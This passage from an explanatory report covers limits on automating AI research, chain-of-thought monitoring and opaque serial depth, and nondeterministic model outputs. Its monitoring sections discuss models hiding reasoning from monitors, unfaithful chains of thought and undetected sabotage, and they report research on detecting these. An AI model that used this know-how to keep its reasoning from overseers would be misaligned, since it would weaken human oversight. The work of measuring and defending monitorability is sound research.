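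This inference is why the match between AI and human teams matters. If agents had a much lower λ than people, they would fall behind even where growing human teams had kept up, and past progress would be a poor guide to what the loop can do. Ord had hoped to find that agents had a much lower λ, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, quotes him as concluding that this "appears to not be the case".

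### A ceiling on parallel research

Under a power law, enough researchers could make research arbitrarily fast, however small λ is. With λ = 0.5, about 19 million times as many researchers could do a month's research in ten minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to halve the cost of making robots at a factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds.

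Trammell therefore adds to the model a ceiling on how many researchers a field can use productively at any time. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes at once. Software for coordinating agents does the same for AI research.

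The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, the ordinary models are right. If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If the ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

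Automated researchers should start with a higher ceiling than people because a new copy can begin with everything another copy knows, without years of education. Trammell expects a large one-time jump from this, though further increases would still take research. But copies also share their biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Fine-tuning could eventually make agents more varied than human teams.

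Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed period. Fixing the period would separate the effect of researchers getting in one another's way from the effect of problems getting harder over the years, which look alike in historical data. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the ceiling had moved.

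### Naam's case for steep diminishing returns

Naam, a futurist, tentatively estimates that the loop still has only a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship followed a power law, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,000 times as many tokens.

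This shows how little a large increase in AI activity can add when something else is scarce, but it isn't a measurement of λ. Experiments need chips as well as agents to design them, so their number can't keep pace with tokens unless the computation available for experiments also grows. The count also leaves out whether the experiments got better.

Naam bases his main argument on the clearest data on larger teams, which he reads as showing logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a score. If ten agents score 5 points more than one, a billion agents score only 45 points more than one. Such returns can't sustain the loop if each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

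A test score is an awkward measure of what extra agents contribute, because it can't go above 100%. A team that raises its score from 90% to 95% gains only 5 points but makes half as many mistakes. Scores may level off as agents are added because few unsolved problems remain on the test, not because the extra agents have stopped helping.

Naam and the loop's proponents also measure different things. He agrees that more agents solve many problems sooner, but doubts that they solve much harder ones. The growth equation, however, depends on speed. If 100 agents find in one day an improvement that would take one agent ten days, that tenfold speedup contributes fully to the loop. Naam's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that self-improvement will need conceptual breakthroughs that additional copies don't provide. He presents this as an expectation, and the experiments on agent teams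 hardly test it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, rejects that premise. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which models have done best, where great persistence turns up many results that people had overlooked. The article also describes a report in which METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated in late 2025 and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, however, find that each unit of progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

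METR's finding is relevant to whether AI speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show how much running more copies contributes, because the acceleration could come from better models instead. METR also relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on unpublished data, so outsiders can't check the finding. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* mentions other possible explanations, including a one-time jump and a shift of computation towards training with rewards.

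### Research steps that have to wait

Adding more agents wouldn't let researchers run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store. Researchers therefore have to use the results of earlier experiments to choose the next ones.

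*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates agent teams on tasks with this structure, such as searching for a better way to pretrain a model. Each step is a variant of an earlier step and can begin only when that one is finished. Later steps generally take longer. Suppose a search has 10 generations of 50 variants, and an agent takes a day to test each variant. One agent would need 500 days and 50 agents would need 10, but a 51st agent would have nothing to do. A company with 500 agents could instead test 500 variants in each generation. Ten generations would still take 10 days, but the company might find a better recipe, or find an equally good one in fewer generations. Chai therefore scores a team by both the share of steps it finishes and the best result it finds.

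If agents spend one day of each round planning and three days training a test model, 20 rounds take 80 days. If the agents think ten times faster, the rounds still take 62 days. If faster chips also made training ten times faster, the total would fall to 8 days. Researchers can shorten the wait by testing ideas on smaller models, but an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

A single training run has serial limits too. The program can use more chips by processing more text in each update, which gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the parameters. At some point the estimate is so good that more text hardly improves it. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this point as the critical batch size. If B is the amount of text per update and B_crit is the critical size, then

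- updates needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)
- text needed = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

where S_min and E_min are the smallest possible numbers of updates and examples. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum of each. With ten times as much text per update, it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of updates but 11 times the minimum text. The run has 45% fewer updates but costs 5.5 times as much computation.

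The critical batch size grows as a model improves, and batches today are much larger than before. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers put the critical size at 1 to 2 million tokens for their largest language models near the end of training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 100.6 million tokens per update, but its critical size may have been smaller, since a company may accept some wasted computation to finish sooner.

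For now, the amount of arithmetic limits large pretraining runs far more than the order in which it must be done. DeepSeek's run took about 36 million layer computations, one after another. If each took only 10 microseconds, the time for two exchanges between chips in the GPU example, the whole chain would take six minutes, whereas large pretraining runs take weeks or months.

Nobody could get close to six minutes, because dividing a run among more chips leaves each chip less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that in a three-month run of more than about 10^28 operations, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time, chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. A run of more than about 10^31 operations would be impossible in that time even if the company accepted that waste. Larger batches, or models with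 fewer and wider layers, would raise these limits. A research loop that needed a new large model every week would reach the limits with much smaller runs than one that could wait three months.

Training with rewards depends more on how fast the model writes. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 minutes at 20 milliseconds per token. A thousand updates that each wait for a new set of attempts then take about 23 days, however many attempts run in parallel. Writing ten times faster reduces this to a little over two days. Companies can also start new attempts before the previous update is finished, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

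### When speed turns into capability

In AI research, a team that finishes sooner can help produce a smarter successor, even though the team itself is no smarter, which is why Understanding AI describes speed and capability as interchangeable in this field. Noam Brown of OpenAI thinks teams won't make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup. With Ord's λ, a threefold speedup takes five to nine times as much research labor, and a 100-fold speedup takes 720 to 10,000 times as much.

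The supply of copies might not limit the growth of AI capability. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* explains that training a model takes so much more computation than running it that its developer can run many copies as soon as training ends. It estimates that the budget for a very large training run could produce at least 20 million tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second each, that is 400,000 copies. But chips that run copies can't run experiments at the same time, and the experiments in each stream still have to run in order.

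Extra thinking can also improve a model more directly. As with AlphaGo Zero, a developer can train a model to immediately give the answers that it first reached through long thinking or with many copies. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes repeating this process as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. The method requires a way to tell whether the extra thinking led to a better answer. In Go, the result of the game shows this, and in mathematics a proof checker can, but for a business strategy it may take years to find out.

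The gains may therefore be concentrated in fields where results can be checked quickly. Overcoming Bias makes this point about mathematics and programming, and doubts that even accelerating progress there would soon transform the rest of the economy. According to Clark, researchers at Google DeepMind expect that in laboratory science, physical resources and testing will limit AI scientists more than a shortage of plausible ideas will. A thousand agents can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but they can't shorten a one-year trial.

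Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects the limits to matter less. He thinks AI will begin to automate AI research, just as it has begun to automate mathematics, and that this will bring much faster gains within a year or two. That could soon lead to billions of agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything. His forecast combines growth in the number, speed and ability of agents, so a low λ wouldn't refute it. Evidence that experiments limit the pace of research would count against it more strongly.

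People can also be the slow step. Liang (2026) models a project as a long list of decisions, a fixed share of which are new enough to need human judgment. If that share is 5%, a project with 1,000 decisions needs human judgment 50 times, and one with 10,000 needs it 500 times. At ten minutes each, the larger project takes at least 83 hours of one person's time, however many agents work on it and however fast they are. Better agents can reduce the time per decision, but in Liang's model human effort still grows in proportion to the project unless the share falls to zero.

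## Whether the reasoning can still be read

A chain of thought that improves a model's answer also leaves a record that others can check. AI companies use chain-of-thought monitors, usually other language models, to read this record and flag signs of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. When outside investigators examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they also relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

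A monitor can read only what a model writes down. Loops, hidden thoughts, text diffusion and agent teams all affect how much a model can work out between readable steps, some far more than others.

### The argument from hard tasks

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why dangerous reasoning should show up in writing. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their argument has three premises:

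- The most serious harms, such as sabotaging a project without anyone noticing, require long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.
- In a standard transformer, any chain longer than one forward pass has to go through text.
- People can understand that text.

If all three are true, at least part of the reasoning behind a serious harm will appear where a monitor can read it.

The premise about transformers is the most secure because it follows from their design. Only the written token returns to the first layer, so in a model with 100 layers, reasoning that needs 1,000 layers in sequence has to pass through text at least nine times.

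The premise that serious harm requires difficult reasoning is weaker. Korbak and colleagues think it is likely to hold for harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call it an open question whether it holds for the most serious harms. As companies trust AI systems with more important decisions, a single bad action could do great damage without much reasoning behind it.

People can understand most chains of thought because models learn to write from human text and mostly keep using words in their ordinary senses. Further training can weaken this tendency. Reasoning models are rewarded for correct answers, whether or not anyone can follow their reasoning, and in earlier experiments some models trained on results alone drifted away from ordinary English. Rewarding the chain of thought itself is also risky, because a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good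 instead of reasoning that reflects how it decides. Developers can reward the chain of thought by mistake, and in April 2026 Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt reported that Anthropic had done so repeatedly.

A model may also write out its reasoning on tasks it could do without writing. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. This habit helps monitors catch misbehavior on easy tasks, but a later model could lose it without becoming less capable.

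### When the chain of thought leaves something out

The main objection to this argument is that a chain of thought can be incomplete or misleading. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar result with a much newer model. On some health questions, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to that opinion.

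These results show that models don't reliably think out loud. They are weaker evidence on whether models need to, because a model can take a hint within a single forward pass. A fairer test of the argument uses tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two groups who ran such tests and found that models struggled to complete the tasks without a monitor detecting it. OpenAI got the same result with Astra. It gave the model secret math problems to solve during ordinary programming work, choosing problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions always detected the extra math.

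That is good evidence for the argument where it applies, but a harmful plan may not need much hidden reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write out pages of harmless work on a hard task while keeping the incriminating part within its forward passes. The argument covers fewer tasks as models become able to do more in one pass.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much a model could do this way. To calculate it, they represent the computation as a circuit of simple operations and mark every point people can read, such as the prompt and each written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a marked point.

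Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without a size limit, any model would count as shallow, because the circuit could be a giant table of every possible answer. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so researchers calculate the depth of a circuit they can write down, which gives an upper bound on the model's depth.

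For example, the toy network with two hidden layers of four neurons has a depth of 9. It takes in one number and puts out one number, so its output can be fed back in as input. Running it three times in a row this way gives a total depth of 27. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read the numbers passed from one run to the next, but 27 if they can't.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. That bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text's length adds only 20 steps to the bound.

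The number of sequential steps grows very differently in other designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the model's vectors. The last column omits the logarithms and counts only the layers or updates that run in sequence, for a model with 100 layers processing 1,000 tokens.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
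| Transformer that reasons in writing | L × (log T + log D) | 100 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1,100 |
| Transformer that reasons in unreadable vectors | L × T × (log T + log D) | 100,000 |

In a recurrent network, an opaque chain can move up one layer or across to the next token, but never back down. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, it can make at most 100 moves up and 1,000 across. Methods like Coconut feed hidden thoughts back into the first layer after every pass, so the chain can go through all 100 layers for every token. A memory of unreadable vectors that lasts between conversations would remove even this limit, because each conversation could continue the chain from the previous one.

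The measure shows how long a hidden calculation could be, but a model may use only a small part of that depth. The result also depends heavily on which points people count as readable, and "readable" has no precise definition.

### Why parallel computation hides so little

Making a model wider adds very little opaque depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

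depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ S + 17)

where S is the length of the text and the logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and room for about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the length of the vectors makes most of its matrices four times as large but raises the depth only to 9,700. Running all the layers twice doubles the depth to 18,600, and feeding the last layer's vector back into the model for 1,000 tokens raises it to 9.3 million.

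Parallel chains of thought and agent teams also add almost no opaque serial depth. Ten thousand agents that communicate in writing have the same opaque serial depth as one, because every message is a point where the reasoning can be read. If they exchanged vectors instead, an opaque chain of computation could run from agent to agent for as long as they kept working.

However, people may not be able to read that much text. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read them all. Checking a team's reasoning therefore depends on other models in practice, even when people can read any given part of it.

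The results are less clear for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built one with 11 billion active parameters that had well under half the depth of the ordinary Gemma 3 12B, and they suggested that such models are generally shallower. But their software gives the opposite result for Gemma 4. The 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version has a depth bound of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-parameter version. These are upper bounds from an automatic calculation, so small differences between models mean little.

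### How readable DiffusionGemma is

DiffusionGemma is the best test so far of whether a less conventional design hides a model's reasoning. Engels and colleagues calculated its opaque serial depth for a text of 256,000 tokens and compared it with that of Gemma 4 26B, its conventional counterpart.

Each round passes on the current tokens, which anyone can read, and a vector for each position that blends the likely tokens. If nobody can read the vectors, all 48 possible rounds form one opaque chain of up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times as long as Gemma 4's. The model usually stops early, which makes the chain about a third of that length. If people can read the vectors, the longest opaque chain lies within a single round and has at most 23,571 steps, 1.1 times as long as Gemma 4's.

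To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues first checked how much of each vector the model needs. They kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and made all the others equal, so that each vector carried information about only a few words. DiffusionGemma did just as well in programming, math and science with the eight most likely tokens at each position, or with only the tokens that had a probability above 3%. On average, the vectors contain little useful information beyond what a short list of words could express.

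The listed words could still be a code, so the researchers checked whether they were related to the finished text. They ran the model on 800 requests from real users and compared the likely tokens in each round with the final output. With the 3% limit, more than 85% of the likely tokens, even in the earliest rounds, matched the final token at that position or one within ten positions, or had a similar meaning. The lists of eight contained many more unexplained tokens, especially in late rounds. By then the model usually gives one token almost all the probability, so the other seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carry hidden information.

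The third test measured whether a monitor can work out what the model did. In one kind of task, the researchers changed the prompt in a way that affected the answer, and the monitor had to detect this from the response. Monitors did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma writes shorter chains of thought, which are usually harder to monitor. But most of its responses covered many canvases, and it works like an ordinary model between canvases. Reasoning that fits within one canvas could be harder to follow.

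A reader can also follow the words without understanding how they came about. Ordinary models write their reasoning in order, while DiffusionGemma can write the main part of a program before its opening lines. In one case, it briefly held two versions of a sentence at once, one with room for a one-digit answer and one with room for a two-digit answer. Engels and colleagues found such overlaps only in the spacing of text, not between different ideas.

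In another case, the finished text left out a necessary step. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following numbers and then replaced it. A monitor would have to read the intermediate rounds to see this, so monitoring would take much more computation.

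Given these tests, 1.1 describes this model much better than 28.6. The tests don't show that the reasoning of text diffusion models will remain readable. DiffusionGemma's design pushes its vectors towards those of real words, but a model with larger canvases or much more training on results might use its vectors differently.

### A measure that developers can apply before training

Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth anyway. They wanted a measure that a company could apply before it trains a model, when nobody can test whether its vectors are readable. Their version, NLS depth, fixes in advance what counts as a readable point. (NLS stands for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated.) A point counts only if it meets these conditions:

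- The model learned to produce output there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible outputs still come from that material, apart from a few markers with a known meaning. New symbols, blends of several words and raw vectors don't qualify.
- The developers have not changed the model so that its words stand for some other kind of data.

Training also must not backpropagate gradients through these points as if they were ordinary vectors, because the model could then learn to encode arbitrary numbers in words.

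By these rules, a diffusion model that passes only tokens between rounds has a low NLS depth, while DiffusionGemma's vectors add a full pass of depth for every round. A looped model's depth grows with the number of loops, and also with every token if later loops overwrite the stored results of earlier ones, as in one version of Huginn. Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's, because a computer can merge its updates in pairs.

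NLS depth is stricter than the original measure about vectors but less strict about text. It counts a chain of thought as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish, because it depends on the design and the general method of training rather than on what the model writes. A low NLS depth therefore doesn't show that anyone can follow a model's reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend using it alongside direct tests.

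The measure can also be misleadingly high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers, but Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition, because the extra steps involve very little arithmetic. The measure is more reliable for distinguishing extreme cases. No openly available model that reasons in writing has an NLS depth above 17,000, while models that pass vectors from token to token could reach millions.

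The disagreement over DiffusionGemma is about how far to trust tools that translate vectors into words. Engels and colleagues have good evidence that a simple tool works for this model. Sheffield and colleagues expect such tools to work less well as models grow, and doubt they can fully replace a written chain of thought. Direct tests are more informative than a fixed rule for judging a finished model, but a fixed rule is more useful to a company deciding what to train next, because it has no finished model to test.

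### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote no reasoning. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote long chains of thought, but it remained on a few tests, including the one with patients' opinions. Astra's actions and final answers alone were somewhat more informative than Sol's, although OpenAI attributes part of this difference to flaws in the tests.

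The UK's AI Security Institute also examined Astra's reasoning. The institute could generally understand the text, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

One explanation is that Astra is more capable. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist says the company's ability to rely on chains of thought is "progressively diminishing" and gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. They have also become much smarter even when they don't write their reasoning down. The three reasons do not include the loops that OpenAI appears to have used in Astra.

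The other explanation is that the loops contributed. Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't rule this out. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. Even a doubling would equal years of depth growth in ordinary transformers.

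OpenAI's evidence against the architectural explanation is narrower than it may seem. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over the form of its chain of thought, for example when a user asks for only lowercase letters. It found that this control increased along with the ability to answer without writing out reasoning. But Subramani suspects that loops also improve that ability, so the explanations based on capability and architecture may overlap.

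The size of the improvement suggests that something changed besides the usual progress. The AI Security Institute estimates that Astra's time horizon in math without written reasoning is about 30 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. Because Astra and Sol may also differ in size and training, the most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they have loops, and compare how much of their reasoning they write down. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

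If loops caused much of the decline, a company could reverse it by returning to ordinary transformers. But if greater ability caused it, chains of thought will become less informative as models improve, even if every company keeps using ordinary transformers.

Astra is still very different from a model that reasons entirely in vectors, whose opaque depth would grow with every token. The detection of the secret math problems also suggests that Astra still has to write out its harder reasoning.

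### Keeping long reasoning in text

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advises companies to prefer designs that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, all else being equal, until other methods give similar insight. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence of how their designs and training methods affect monitoring. This would help outsiders because companies rarely publish the designs of their leading models. The public learned about Astra's loops, for example, from a news report.

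Korbak and colleagues suggest that if a model becomes harder to monitor during training, its developer could use an earlier version instead. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit, which it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

So far, published results give developers only a modest reason to abandon text. The full-bandwidth transformer gained about 17% for the same amount of computation, and Coconut scored lower than written reasoning on school math. Engels and colleagues add that models learn to reason in words from the start, so moving away from words would probably take a lot of extra training. A company that found a much larger advantage would face a harder choice, especially if it expected competitors to use the same method.

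## Whether behaviour can be repeated and forecast

A model may answer the same question differently the next time, even if people can read how it reached its first answer. Whether that makes it unpredictable depends on the sense of the word. A system is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. It has a known spread if its outputs vary with known frequencies, as with a die. It is foreseeable if people can tell in advance what it will do in a situation nobody has tested.

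A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Nobody can make a die repeat its last roll, but the probability of each result is known exactly. Rule 110, a row of cells that can carry out any computation, repeats perfectly, yet nobody knows how to predict a cell's state far ahead without a long chain of steps.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Language models normally pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they have calculated. Users can make the model always take the most likely token by setting the "temperature" to zero, but answers from commercial services still vary.

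The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ leaves it unchanged. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the operations:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

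Parallel computation changes the order in which numbers are added. One core adds four numbers as ((a + b) + c) + d, while two cores can compute a + b and c + d at the same time and then add the results. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes when a chip uses each method. If only one request needs such a sum, the chip splits it between two cores to keep both busy. If four requests each need one, each core computes whole sums instead. The rounding of one user's numbers therefore depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

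A normal forward pass contains no sums whose order depends on which core finishes first, though people often blame differences between runs on cores finishing at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. In mixture-of-experts models, other users can also affect the output more directly, because the blocks that process a token can depend on which other texts are in the batch, according to *DiFR* (2025).

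To measure the variation, the researchers gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Rounding changes a token only if the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested this in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* by slightly changing a small model's internal vectors. The text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where two tokens were nearly tied, and it never changed in 2,560 trials where one token was clearly ahead. Some of their changes were much larger than rounding errors, so these figures don't measure how often real hardware changes a token.

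Once two runs differ by one token, serial writing makes the difference grow, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of an agent on the same programming task at temperature zero. They matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Only the second run solved the task. Longer chains of thought give more chances for a token to differ. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, it will affect about 10% of answers with 1,000 tokens but 63% of those with 10,000.

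### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by making the chip add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. But no single order is efficient for both small and large batches, so fixing the order leaves some of the chip's parallel capacity unused. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

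Repeatable answers can also slow down service for users who don't need them. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a server generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the software switched the whole batch to the slower method, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. *LLM-42* proposes generating tokens at full speed for every request, then rechecking them in fixed-size blocks only for requests that need repeatable answers. If the recheck produces a different token, the model resumes from that point. In more than half of the requests, the model never had to go back.

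Zhao and colleagues instead pad every batch to the same size with dummy requests, so the chip always does its calculations in the same order. Generating one step of output for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with a fixed order for every batch size, and 32.6 with dummy requests.

Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored keys and values from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models. Most versions passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all of them sometimes calculated different values for the same text with Gemma 3 4B. A small difference in these values need not change the words. Qin and colleagues also built a program whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and used computer-checked proofs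 to show why. It is still slower than the ordinary modes.

These guarantees apply to one kind of hardware and one version of the software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with the model always choosing the most likely token. With 16-bit numbers, a small reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition math problems had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or almost three problems. Using 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated the variation but took twice as much memory.

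Repeatability makes it easier to find bugs and reconstruct what a model did. It can also help in training with rewards, where one program generates the model's attempts and another calculates how to adjust the model. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, small differences between the two programs' results made training collapse. Making the results identical prevented this, but so did a standard statistical correction.

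*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against repeatable answers as a general goal, because they hide the range of answers a model could give. This is a good argument against judging a model by one run, but a tester can sample many answers and still record how to reproduce each one.

### When more attempts make results steadier

Combining many attempts narrows the spread only if their errors differ. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, the mistake it makes on average, and variance, the variation between attempts:

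error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 100, and a model's estimates average 110 with a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. Averaging 16 independent attempts divides the variance by 16, so the average squared error falls to 100 + 25 = 125. More attempts cannot reduce it below 100, because every attempt has the same bias of 10.

Hägele and colleagues sampled several 2025 models at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. Long serial reasoning therefore makes individual failures harder to predict, but it also means that repeated attempts can correct a larger share of the errors.

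A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, so its errors for the worst-predicted group were about as large with five runs as with one.

A common formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra attempts. If the errors of N attempts have a correlation of ρ, the attempts are worth about

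N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. A majority vote can still become very reliable where most attempts are right, but *Odds Law* (2026) proves that more copies can't correct the result where a shared cause makes most of them wrong.

Giving copies of a model different instructions may not be enough to make their errors less correlated. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had a model attempt each of 50 olympiad-level math problems eight times and took a vote on the answers. With identical prompts, 21 runs scored between 34 and 42, with an average of 39.3. Prompting the model to use four different strategies across the attempts gave a score of 38, which is within that range. Nitarach attributes this to the errors already being uncorrelated, but the formula used can't show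 that, because it gives −1/(N − 1) for any mixture of right and wrong answers across N attempts, such as −0.5 for three attempts.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out that different models usually make a better panel than copies of one model. But different models also share many errors. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

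*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because even perfect forecasters can't know how chance events will turn out. If two of them give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors always match. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly notes that models may agree more than expected simply because some questions are hard for all of them.

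### Whether analog chips would add to the variation

Noise in analog chips would add variation that a fixed order of addition can't remove. At temperature zero, this noise could change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, as rounding does.

Small noise would probably matter little with ordinary sampling. Suppose a token has a probability of 60%, and noise changes this to 61% in one run and 59% in the next. The random choice of token adds far more variation than that, and the model still picks this token about 60% of the time.

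Drift in the stored weights is more serious because it can push every run on a chip in the same direction. Averaging over more runs on that chip doesn't remove this bias.

Analog noise would also make runs harder to reconstruct. In ordinary sampling, a formula generates the random numbers from a starting value, so software that records this value can replay the model's choices, but it can't replay the noise in a physical device. An investigator could run the same model on a digital chip, but might get a different answer.

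### Why teams are harder to forecast

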